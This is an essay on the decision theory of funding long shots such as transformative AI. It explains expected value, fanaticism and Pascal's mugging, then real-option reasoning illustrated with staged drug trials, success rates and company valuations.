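# Is It Rational or Fanatical to Invest for a Small Chance of Transformative AI?

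## The question and the terms it needs

People who defend large spending on artificial intelligence often argue that each investment will probably bring back little, but a rare success would be big enough to cover the failures. A company, government or donor spends a known sum now for an uncertain chance at an outcome far larger than any it has recorded. Drug developers and energy agencies reason in a similar way. Investors in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time) apply the argument to their own spending, and so do people who fund work on making those systems safe. Critics reply that anyone who imagines a large enough prize can justify any expense.

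If a fund pays $10 million for a 5% chance at a business worth $1 billion, it has a 95% chance of losing the money. Whether it should invest depends on how it values money and how much it trusts the 5% estimate. The same is true of investing in AI, where the sums are larger and the odds much less certain.

### What the spending comes to in 2026

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest networks of data centres. By the end of October, the guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had given investors added up to $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that their total for 2026 is nearly three times the level of two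 years earlier.

A total for four companies leaves out the rest of the industry and may include spending unrelated to AI. The economist Joseph Briggs and his team tried to correct for both problems in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). They began with the analysts' consensus of $794 billion for the US hyperscalers, subtracted what those firms were already spending in 2022, and added other AI-exposed companies, including private and foreign ones. This gave about $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion is in the United States, or 1.8% of its GDP. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other official investment and trade data, gave close to the same totals, though Briggs concedes that some of the assumptions are hard to verify. In a later and wider count of the cloud companies, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex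 to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026), the research firm TrendForce expects spending to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027.

| Source | What it covers | 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, 30 October | Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, from company guidance | $720–740 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, 7 August | Capital spending of US hyperscalers, analysts' consensus | $794 billion |
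| Telecompaper, October | Capital spending of nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese | $957 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, 7 August | AI-related investment worldwide | About $1 trillion |

The trillion is only partly a bet on a transformed economy. The same data centres already rent computing power to ordinary customers, so a firm might earn its money back even if AI stays useful but not transformative. The argument from small chances has to justify only the spending that ordinary revenue would not cover, and nobody outside the companies knows how much that is.

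### Transformative AI

The enormous outcome in these arguments is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced this definition for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

A rough numerical picture may help. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years. If AI pushed growth to 20%, the economy would double in under four years, and a child would live through several doublings before leaving school. An AI boom that raised growth from 2% to 2.2% would make many people rich and would still fall far short. (The 20% is only an illustration.)

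The definition depends on AI's effects, so a system could outperform experts in many subjects without meeting it if the economy carried on much as before. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, so two people who quote very different odds may have different events in mind. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives Karnofsky's definition alongside a stricter one, AI that allows machines, unaided, to do every economically valuable task better than humans. A world that met the stricter definition would almost certainly meet Karnofsky's, but not vice versa, so the stricter event should be less likely by any given date.

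### Expected value and expected utility

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

For the fund, that is 5% of $1 billion plus 95% of nothing, or $50 million, five times what it pays. Expected value theory is the rule that the option with the higher expected value is better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe it as the most common normative model for simple gambles like this. The values need not be money. In an example from the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, one charity saves one life for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second charity will probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives, so by this rule it is the better option.

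Expected utility is the same sum after each outcome's value is converted to utility, a scale on which extra value may count for less and less. Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that utility can be any increasing function of value, and some versions have an upper limit.

Suppose utility is the square root of wealth in millions of dollars. An entrepreneur whose entire wealth is $10 million has a utility of 3.16. If she stakes all of it on the fund's bet, she has a 5% chance of $1 billion, so her expected utility is 0.05 × √1,000, or 1.58, and she should refuse. A fund with $10 billion starts at a utility of 100. If it makes the same bet, its expected utility is 0.95 × √9,990 + 0.05 × √10,990, or 100.19, so it should accept. The odds and the prize are the same, but the $10 million stake is all of the entrepreneur's wealth and only 0.1% of the fund's.

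### Fanaticism, and how it differs from a long shot

In decision theory, fanaticism is a thesis about gambles. Wilkinson, who defends it, states it formally: for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same thesis recklessness.

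It matters that the probability is fixed first and the prize then grows until it is big enough to outweigh the certain outcome. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε gives the gamble the higher expected value. For example, a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people has an expected value of ten lives, so it beats saving one person for certain.

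Wilkinson illustrates the consequence with a choice between two charities, which he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours it even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive.

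The fund's 5% bet is risky but not fanatical, because the decision to take it depends on the probability of success. The bet breaks even at a 1% chance. If an adviser showed that the true figure was 0.5%, the expected payoff would drop to $5 million, and a fund guided by expected value should decline. In a fanatical argument, lowering the probability doesn't change the conclusion, because the defender can offset any cut with a larger prize. A person could take every bet like the fund's and still reject fanaticism, for instance by giving no weight to chances below one in a trillion.

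Reasoning is fanatical, then, only when it assumes that a large enough prize can outweigh any probability, however tiny. The amount of money doesn't matter, so a $2,000 donation can be fanatical while a $200 billion budget can be an ordinary risk. Beckstead and Thomas observe that probability has no natural threshold between high and low, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an argument that rests on a one-in-a-million chance is fanatical.

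The standard test case is Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007) coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging*, where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our world to kill more people than anyone could write down in digits. In the better-known version, from Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, the stranger wants Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits to hear these odds before naming his final prize, 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal, who puts no limit on the value of extra happy days, hands over the wallet.

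A bet can have terrible odds without being a Pascal's mugging. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares a man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic with a warlord who will release life-saving medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but he would pay only the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles would be a freak event in the world as we understand it, whereas working magic would mean that we had misunderstood the world. Transformative AI looks much more like the snow, since engineers are already building the systems that might lead to it. Claims about how one donation will alter the next billion years are harder to classify.

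### Who is paying

The same odds can be good for one payer and bad for another.

The textbook case for expected value fits a diversified investor best, because gains on some bets tend to offset losses on others. Among 100 independent bets like the fund's, the chance that all fail is about 0.6%. But bets on AI may well fail together. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), a survey of finance experts, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania warned that the hyperscalers have come to dominate stock market indices. An investor who buys the whole market may therefore be less diversified than it seems. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed that there is probably a risk to the wider economy, but still called the balance of risk and return "extremely favorable".

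A company staking its own future is more like the entrepreneur with $10 million. Its shareholders can own other things, but its managers and staff cannot spread their jobs across a hundred firms. Unlike a passive investor, it also fears that a rival will take the prize first, and it may find it hard to stop spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, some of it over decades, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

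Governments have to count gains and losses that don't appear in any company's accounts, such as tax revenue, national security and the cost of a recession. Duncan Weldon, in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), argues that the boom's concentrated risk to the whole economy matters much more than losses to a few over-optimistic investors. Stanford economist John Cochrane disagreed on the Chicago Booth Review panel. He thinks the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, like war or a financial crisis, and sees AI as one big bet comparable to the internet in 1999.

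The philanthropist is the payer most exposed to the charge of fanaticism. Extra money matters less and less to the person who has it, which protects the entrepreneur in the square-root example, but it is much less obvious that the thousandth life saved matters less than the first. A donor who counts every life equally and adds them up without limit therefore lacks this protection. The donor must also consider the chance of making a difference, which is the probability that this particular payment changes the outcome. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) builds a new version of the mugging around this probability. A man in need of a pint says that £2 could decide whether a vaccine against a catastrophic plague gets made. Pascal gives his story odds of one in a billion, and gives odds of one in a million to the idea that £2 would decide the outcome. The man replies that humanity,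 if it survives, could sustain a billion lives at a time for another billion years. With these figures, buying the pint saves an expected thousand years of life.

### The positions

Four positions recur in the dispute, and some of them are compatible. Many economists of research and development hold that a long shot is rational when the funder can pay in stages, making each payment only if the previous step succeeded. Wilkinson holds that any odds are acceptable if the prize is large enough, a view with few other defenders, though he counts Blaise Pascal and Derek Parfit among them. A third position puts a ceiling on utility, as the economist Kenneth Arrow advocated. A fourth allows a decision-maker to ignore any chance below some threshold, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed.

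The remaining position is that the chance is not small, so the dispute hardly arises. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, according to Open Philanthropy's guide to its staff's key writings on AI. Those odds are twice the fund's. But they are the odds that transformative AI arrives, and a single donor's chance of affecting that outcome may be many orders of magnitude smaller.

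## How option value can justify a long shot

Paying in stages can justify a long shot because the funder seldom pays the full cost of a project that fails. Standard investment appraisal leaves this out.

### What net present value leaves out

The standard test is net present value (NPV): expected future receipts minus costs, discounted to today, for a plan fixed in advance. If Rₜ and Cₜ are the expected receipts and costs in year t, and r is the yearly discount rate, then

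NPV = Σ (Rₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due next year is worth $100 today. Business schools teach that a firm should invest in a project if the project's net present value (NPV) is above zero.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that this rule fails for investments that a firm can postpone but cannot undo. His example is a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory would be ready immediately and make one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay at that level. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected revenue has a present value of $1,100. Building now therefore has an NPV of $300, so by the usual rule the firm should build.

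But suppose the firm waits a year to see the price. If it is $150, the factory will be worth $1,650, so the firm builds it for $800. If it is $50, the factory would be worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build. An even chance of an $850 gain, discounted for the year's delay, is worth $386 today. Even after giving up a year's sales, the firm is $86 better off than if it had built right away.

The $300 would justify building today if the firm had to build now or never. But this firm can also wait, and building today gives up that option. Pindyck counts the lost option as part of the factory's cost. The $800 for the building plus $386 for the option makes $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth, so the firm should wait. It would do better to build at once if the factory cost less than $642 or if the chance of a price rise were above 88%.

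### Projects as options

A firm in this position holds something very like a call option. In finance, a call option gives its holder the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a set price (the exercise price) on or before some date. If the share is worth S when the holder decides, and the exercise price is K, the option pays

max(0, S − K)

because nobody has to buy a share for more than it is worth.

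Suppose an option gives its holder the right to buy a share for $50 a year from now. If the share is equally likely to end the year at $40 or $60, the holder gains $10 half the time and lets the option lapse the other half, for an average gain of $5. If the share is equally likely to end at $20 or $80, the average gain is $15. The share's own average price is $50 in both cases. The wider spread triples the value of the option because the holder collects all of the extra gain and bears none of the extra loss. Someone who had promised to buy the share at $50 would expect to break even in both cases, but could gain or lose more in the second.

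Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, applied the idea to companies. He divided a firm's market value into V(A), the value of the assets it already has, and V(G), the value of its chances to invest later on good terms. These growth opportunities are call options on real assets, with the future investment as the exercise price. The firm invests only if the asset turns out to be worth more than the investment. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, credits Myers with coining the term "real options" in 1977. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to start, expand, delay or stop a project later, when more is known.

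How long should a firm hold such an option before using it? McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, answered this for a project whose value V wanders at random while its cost I stays fixed. Pindyck restates their model, and in the simplest case (where each year of waiting forgoes a return equal to the interest rate r) the firm should invest only once V reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1), with β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

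Here σ is the project's volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in its value. With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. The multiple is about 1.4 at a volatility of 10% and about 2.8 at 30%. McDonald and Siegel also arrived at a multiple of two, under assumptions they considered ordinary. They found that the chance to invest in a project whose NPV is zero today can be worth 25% of the project's cost, because the project may improve and the firm can ignore it if it doesn't.

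More uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable, but it also gives a firm more reason to wait before investing. Pindyck thinks this helps explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and future prices became harder to predict. They paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Economists call the ability to delay an irreversible decision until some uncertainty has cleared the option to wait, and Avinash Dixit and Pindyck built much of their 1994 textbook on investment around it. The more income a firm forgoes by waiting, the lower the return it should require before investing, and a firm that expects a rival to move in may not be able to wait.

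### When to start and when to wait

So far, option theory seems to count against long shots. A speculative project's value tends to be volatile, which raises the hurdle for investing, so its owner should wait. The case for starting anyway depends on how the uncertainty will be resolved.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. One comes from wages, material prices and regulations, which change whether or not the firm does anything. The other, which he calls technical uncertainty, is about how difficult the project is, and this becomes clear only as somebody does the work.

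Suppose a project needs $1 now, has an even chance of then needing another $4, and brings in $2.80 if finished. If the firm commits to finishing, the expected cost is $3, so the NPV is −$0.20. But if it spends the first dollar and abandons the project if it needs the other $4, its expected gain is $0.40, which is half of $2.80 minus the dollar. The firm should start now, since waiting would teach it nothing about the cost.

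In Pindyck's other example, a project costs $3 today and brings in $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting a year and investing only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average, because the firm learns the new cost without spending anything.

Investors in research learn mostly by funding it, though a drug developer also faces prices and rival products that change whether or not it invests. Hauschild and Reimsbach (2014), in *Modeling sequential R&D investments*, agree that technical uncertainty gives no reason to wait. They treat a research programme as a chain of options on options. The first payment buys an option to continue, and each later payment exercises one option and buys the next.

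*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, had already made a similar argument about whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. It argued that the debate should be about whether the fuel looked promising enough to pay for one more round of investigation, rather than about a crash programme to build a large industry by 1990.

A two-stage model in the same paper shows how much the change of question can matter. The stages cost K₁ and K₂, and the project's expected reward is R. Finishing the first stage will raise that expectation by σ₁ or lower it by σ₁, with equal chances. A government that has to decide once and for all should go ahead only if R is greater than K₁ + K₂. One that can stop after bad news should start if

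R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂

If the two stages cost 10 and 100, the expected reward is 100 and σ₁ is 60, the single decision fails because 100 is less than 110. The staged one passes because 160 is more than 120, and the programme is worth 20. Half the time, the government will stop after the first stage and lose the 10 it spent. Weitzman and colleagues warn against calling that money wasted, since the programme was worth starting only because the government could stop. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives the general theory.

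### Three trials

The effect is stronger when there are more stages and the expensive ones come last. Suppose a company has a drug that must pass three trials. The trials cost $10 million, $30 million and $150 million, and they succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. If all three succeed, the company collects $2 billion, ignoring discounting. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%.

A company that commits to the whole programme at the start pays 190 for a 9% chance of 2,000. The project's expected value is 180 − 190, or −10, so the company should decline.

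If the company instead stages the spending, paying for each trial only if the last one succeeded, we can value the investment by working backwards from the last decision. After two successes, the company would pay 150 for a 60% chance of 2,000, which has an expected net value of 1,200 − 150, or 1,050. The 40 it has already spent doesn't count because it is gone either way. When the company decides whether to fund the second trial, success in that trial is therefore worth 1,050. The same method gives the value of the first trial.

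| Decision | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Cost | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third trial | 0.6 | 2,000 | 150 | 1,050 |
| Second trial | 0.3 | 1,050 | 30 | 285 |
| First trial | 0.5 | 285 | 10 | 132.5 |

The project is worth 132.5. Subtracting the expected cost from the expected payoff of 180 gives the same answer. The company always pays 10, pays 30 half the time and pays 150 in 15% of cases, so the expected cost is 10 + 15 + 22.5 = 47.5, and 180 − 47.5 = 132.5.

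The drug will still fail 91 times in 100, but 50 of those failures cost the company 10, 35 cost it 40, and only 6 cost it the full 190.

Staging also lowers the chance of success that a funder needs. The fully committed company needs an overall chance of at least 9.5%. If all the extra doubt is about the first trial, the staged company should pay its 10 as long as that trial has at least a 3.5% chance of success, which makes the overall chance about 0.6%. Below that threshold it should refuse, so the argument is not fanatical.

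### Five conditions

The 132.5 depends on five conditions, and changing the example shows how much rests on each.

Option value can justify the long shot only if the company can lose no more than its stake. If a failure in the third trial also left it with a bill of 2,000 for harm to patients, the project's value would drop to 12.5, and with a bill much above 2,200 nothing would be left. McDonald and Siegel open their paper with a harsher case, a canal through the Everglades, where the damage to the wetland would remain even if the government regretted building it.

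The company must also be able to spend in stages. If it had to spend 150 on the facility for the third trial before starting the first, it could still skip the second trial after a failure in the first, but the project would be worth only 5.

Each stage has to yield information before the next payment is due. If a company ran all three trials at once to save time, the project's value would fall back to −10. Running only the two cheap trials together would reduce the value much less, to 117.5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from pausing once before the big payment, which fits a remark by Weitzman and colleagues that three or four stopping points are, for practical purposes, as good as infinitely many. The order also matters, since the project would be worth only about 10 if the trial costing 150 came first and the trial costing 10 came last.

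The company must be able to stop after a failure, and must actually do so. Continuing to the end after every failure would turn 132.5 into −10, and doing so after half of them would leave about 61. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that a sequence of investments is not by itself a real option. They worry that as a firm explores and finds new things it could do, it becomes less clear when it should give up. For example, a drug that fails against one cancer may look promising against another. *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals*, a guide from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, lists this kind of pivot among the options that add value. It sometimes does, but a team that can always find a new use for its drug never has to admit that the project has failed. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) takes a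 milder view and places the danger of continuing to fund failing projects mainly outside unregulated, profit-making companies, which leaves governments and charities among the funders most at risk.

Finally, whoever decides whether to continue has to bear the cost. Suppose the chance of success in the third trial has fallen to 2%. The trial costs 150 and has an expected payoff of 40, so the company should stop. But if a government pays 90% of the cost, the company spends only 15 for the same expected payoff and carries on.

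Myers describes the opposite distortion. If the company owes its lenders 1,800, the shareholders will keep only 200 of the prize. At the original odds they would pay 150 for an expected 120, so they would abandon a trial worth 1,050. Projects can also end too soon when managers know more than their investors, according to a model Pindyck cites in the 1992 paper.

### Setting the volatility

The three-trial example needs a probability for each step, whereas the standard formulas for valuing share options need a volatility. The best known, the Black–Scholes formula, uses the asset's current value, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility. For a listed share, the first four are easy to look up. Analysts estimate the volatility from the share's past prices or calculate it from the current prices of options on the share.

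The formula assumes that a trader can cancel out the risk. In Pindyck's widget example, a trader owns the option to build the factory and has sold 8.5 widgets short, meaning she has sold borrowed widgets and must buy them back later. Next year her position will be worth −$425 whether the price goes up or down. A position without risk has to earn the risk-free interest rate, so the option is worth $386 today, however cautious or bold investors are.

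To do this she must be able to trade widgets, or some other asset whose price moves exactly as theirs does. An unproven drug has no such asset, and WIPO concludes that Black–Scholes is often not a valid technique for real options. Pindyck's alternative is the backward calculation used for the three trials, though he concedes that without such an asset there is no theory for choosing the discount rate.

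Borison valued the same option by three published methods and got very different answers. In his example, a firm could buy and develop a gas field for $175 million, or pay $20 million for an option to do so in two years.

| Method | Value of the field | Volatility | Value of the option | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the figures from a similar listed gas company | $157 million | 25% | $19 million | Buy neither |
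| Use the analyst's own estimates in the same formula | $225 million | 30% | $71 million | Buy the option |
| Simulate the field's future cash flows | $322 million | 25% | $113 million | Buy the field now |

Most of the gap comes from the value of the field. If the field is worth $157 million, raising the volatility from 25% to 30% adds only about $4 million to the option's value. But the option costs $20 million, so a volatility of 27% would be enough to make it worth buying, and traders' prices for options on the listed company implied volatilities from 25% to 30%. At 60%, the option would be worth about $49 million, even though the field would still be worth less than it costs.

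This is especially awkward for long shots, because the less anyone knows about a project, the easier it is to defend a high volatility estimate, and a higher estimate makes the project look better. WIPO tells firms to study similar ventures by others before choosing a figure, and not to choose a high one merely because they don't understand the project. Simulation does not remove the problem, because *Monte Carlo Estimation of Project Volatility for Real Options Analysis* finds that the existing procedures overstate volatility. The model by Weitzman and colleagues suggests a stricter standard, in which only the uncertainty that the research will resolve adds value.

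*Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* holds that managers who accept discounted cash flow have no grounds for objecting that a project has no traded twin, because calculating an NPV already assumes a market value for something that nobody trades. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) relies on Grasselli's proof that the freedom to choose when to invest keeps a positive value for a cautious investor even when she can hedge none of the risks. These are good reasons to think that the option is worth something, but they don't help much in estimating how much, because an option formula needs a volatility as well as everything that an NPV needs.

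Published valuations could partly make up for this by showing how much their results change when the inputs do. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 journal articles to see how well they do this. In 66% of them, only one input was varied at a time. Only four articles used global methods, which vary all the inputs together, and 94% used only local ones. Two thirds tested between two and five inputs. The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because the review searched for articles that mention sensitivity analysis, and most articles on real options do not mention it in their abstracts or keywords. The review shows that few published valuations have been tested thoroughly, but it did not compare them with what happened afterwards, so it cannot show that they are wrong.

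Checking the three trials' probabilities one at a time can miss an error that affects them all. Suppose the company has been too hopeful and every probability it estimated is twice the true value. Halving only the first lowers the project's value to about 61, only the second to about 54, and only the third to about 43, so the project still looks well worth funding on each check. Halving all three lowers its value to −0.6.

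## What drug and energy research show about option reasoning

The three-trial project would not be worth funding if every probability in it were half what the company believed. Drug developers have an unusual way to guard against such overestimates, because other companies have run the same kinds of trial thousands of times and analysts have counted the outcomes.

### How often drugs succeed

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for evidence that the drug helps patients, and Phase III repeats that test on a much larger scale. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then reviews the results.

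*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each consisting of one drug tested against one disease. At the success rates it found, a drug entering Phase I has a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. The table compares its figures with two earlier counts reported in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

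| Period | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III | Pass review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–11 | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 2011–20 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–23 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

The Phase I pass rate has changed most, from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor thinks this is partly because companies now often enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so they drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. Option reasoning supports this. In the three-trial example, if 30% of drugs passed the first trial and 50% passed the second, instead of the other way round, the overall chance of success would still be 9%, but the project would be worth 138.5 instead of 132.5.

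Earlier stopping can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the success rates of the later phases, and those have fallen too. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs, and that the growing share of cancer programmes pulls the average down. Of the cancer drugs that enter Phase I, 4.7% reach the market, compared with 19.1% of drugs for blood diseases.

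*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025. Among small companies that used AI to find or design their drugs, 75% of programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, far more than at similar companies that did not use AI this way. Their Phase II rate was about the same as other companies'. The group is small, and too few of its drugs have reached Phase III to show whether the advantage lasts.

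These rates depend on what counts as one bet. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted active ingredients instead of programmes. From 2006 to 2022, 18 large companies tested 2,092 ingredients and won 274 FDA approvals, and the average success rate per company was 14.3%, about twice Chancellor's figure. If a drug fails against four diseases and wins approval for a fifth, Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success in one attempt, whereas Chancellor counts one in five. The 18 companies are also larger and more experienced than most. The lower figure suits a fund that pays for each disease separately.

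A success rate also doesn't measure how much each success earns. Among the 18 companies, AbbVie had the lowest rate, at 8.1%, and Amgen the highest, at 22.8%. But AbbVie owned Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with total sales of nearly $200 billion.

### What the trials cost

*Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs* puts the expected cost of developing a non-orphan drug, one that doesn't treat a rare disease, at $4.6 million for Phase I, $10.0 million for Phase II and $28.5 million for Phase III, in 2013 dollars. These figures include the return that investors give up while they wait, and they are averages over every drug that enters Phase I, most of which never reach Phase III. Correcting for this with the 2003–11 success rates gives about $5 million, $16 million and $140 million for the trials themselves.

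The next table combines these costs with the 2014–23 success rates.

| Stage | Drugs that start it, out of 100 | Drugs that stop there | Cost for each drug that starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 100 | 53 | $5 million |
| Phase II | 47 | 34 | $16 million |
| Phase III | 13 | 6 | $140 million |
| Review | 7 | Fewer than 1 | Not included |

A company that pays for each phase only if the last one succeeded spends about $31 million per drug on average, and breaks even if an approved drug is worth about $460 million. A company that committed to all three phases at the start would need an approved drug to be worth about $2.4 billion to break even. These figures show the size of the effect but can't be used to price a particular drug, because the costs and success rates come from different years and the cost of finding the drug is missing.

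Failures make up most of the cost of a successful drug. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* examines 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Their median direct cost was $150 million. The cost of capital raised it to $193 million, and the cost of abandoned drugs raised it to $708 million. With both included, the mean was higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

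Other estimates differ widely. Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues, in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate a mean cost per new drug of $172.7 million, or $879.3 million including the costs of failures and capital (Solomon 2024, *Mean Cost of Bringing New Drug to U.S. Market Is $879.3 Million*). Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion in research spending per new drug.

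### Merck's calculation

*Retrospective Insights from Real Options in R&D* (Lint, 2002) reports that the drug company Merck was the first to openly adopt option pricing for research. Judy Lewent, then Merck's chief financial officer, described one case in a 1994 interview with the *Harvard Business Review*. Merck was considering a deal, code-named Project Gamma, with a small biotechnology company. It would pay fees and development costs for about two years, and could then decide whether to make the much larger investment needed to bring a product to market.

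Merck's analysts used the Black–Scholes formula, with the present value of the product's expected cash flows as the asset and the later investment as the exercise price. They set the option's life at two to four years because they expected competitors to have closed the market after that. They assumed volatility of 40% to 60%, based on the shares of biotechnology companies. They calculated that the option was worth considerably more than the initial payments.

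The option's value varies widely across those ranges. A product worth exactly what the later investment costs has an NPV of zero. At the 4.5% interest rate Merck used, a two-year option on that product with 40% volatility is worth 26% of the investment, and a four-year option with 60% volatility is worth 50%.

Edward Bowman and Gary Moskowitz re-examined the Merck case in 2001 and argued that it is hard to find an option model whose assumptions match a real project, and hard to estimate the inputs even then. Black–Scholes assumes that value changes in many small steps, for example, but a failed trial can wipe out a drug's value in a day. The formula also makes an option more valuable the longer it lasts. Merck limited the option to four years because it expected rivals to enter, but rivals may well reduce a product's value before they close its market. Lint adds that Merck's method assumes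 a single project is exactly as risky as the shares it is compared with, although a company usually has several projects.

Merck may still have been right to sign. A staged deal that lets a large company pay a little, learn for two years and then have the option to walk away is attractive whatever value the formula gives.

### Agouron and PharmaMar

A better test is to value a whole company and compare the result with its share price. *Valuation of a Biotechnology Firm*, by Kellogg, Charnes and Demirer, does this for Agouron Pharmaceuticals, which was developing the HIV drug Viracept and had no operating income from products until 1997. The paper adds up the values of Agouron's projects, using industry averages for costs, sales and chances of success, and divides the total by the number of shares and warrants. It uses two methods. The first is a decision tree, which weights each possible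 outcome by its probability. The second is a binomial lattice, a branching diagram of possible values, with an added option to develop a second drug.

| Date | Viracept's progress | Decision tree | Lattice | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | Laboratory and animal tests | $4.31 | $4.51 | $5.63 |
| October 1994 | Agouron announces Phase I | $5.70 | $5.87 | $5.63 |
| June 1995 | End of financial year | $7.17 | $8.51 | $11.81 |
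| June 1996 | End of financial year | $10.26 | $10.44 | $19.50 |
| December 1996 | Agouron announces its application to the FDA | $15.05 | $15.45 | $33.88 |

The values were fairly close to the market price in 1994 but less than half of it by the end of 1996. Even the best match, in October 1994, was partly luck, because the decision-tree value had risen 32% since June while the share price was the same on both dates.

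Kellogg and colleagues think that investors had stopped treating Viracept as an average drug. Their model allowed eight years from the start of Phase II to launch, but Viracept took less than two. The model also gave an 80% chance that a drug's sales would peak below $100 million a year, and Viracept sold over $400 million in its first full year. After the researchers adjusted the timing, sales and success rates to fit Viracept, the decision-tree value was 19.1% above the share price in June 1996 and 15.9% below it in December. They chose these adjustments knowing what had happened, so their explanation of the gap doesn't count as a successful prediction.

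In their figures for an average drug, a project just starting in the laboratory has a 12.9% chance of approval and an expected value of about $0.8 million. If the company had to pay for every stage regardless of results, the expected value would be about −$17 million. One approved drug in ten is a breakthrough, so the project has a 1.3% chance of producing one. If breakthroughs earned only as much as average drugs, the project would lose $6.7 million on average.

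The base rates matter just as much. Kellogg and colleagues assumed that 24% of drugs entering Phase I would reach the market. If we use Chancellor's success rates for 2014–23 instead and keep the same costs and sales, the expected value falls from $0.8 million to −$7.6 million.

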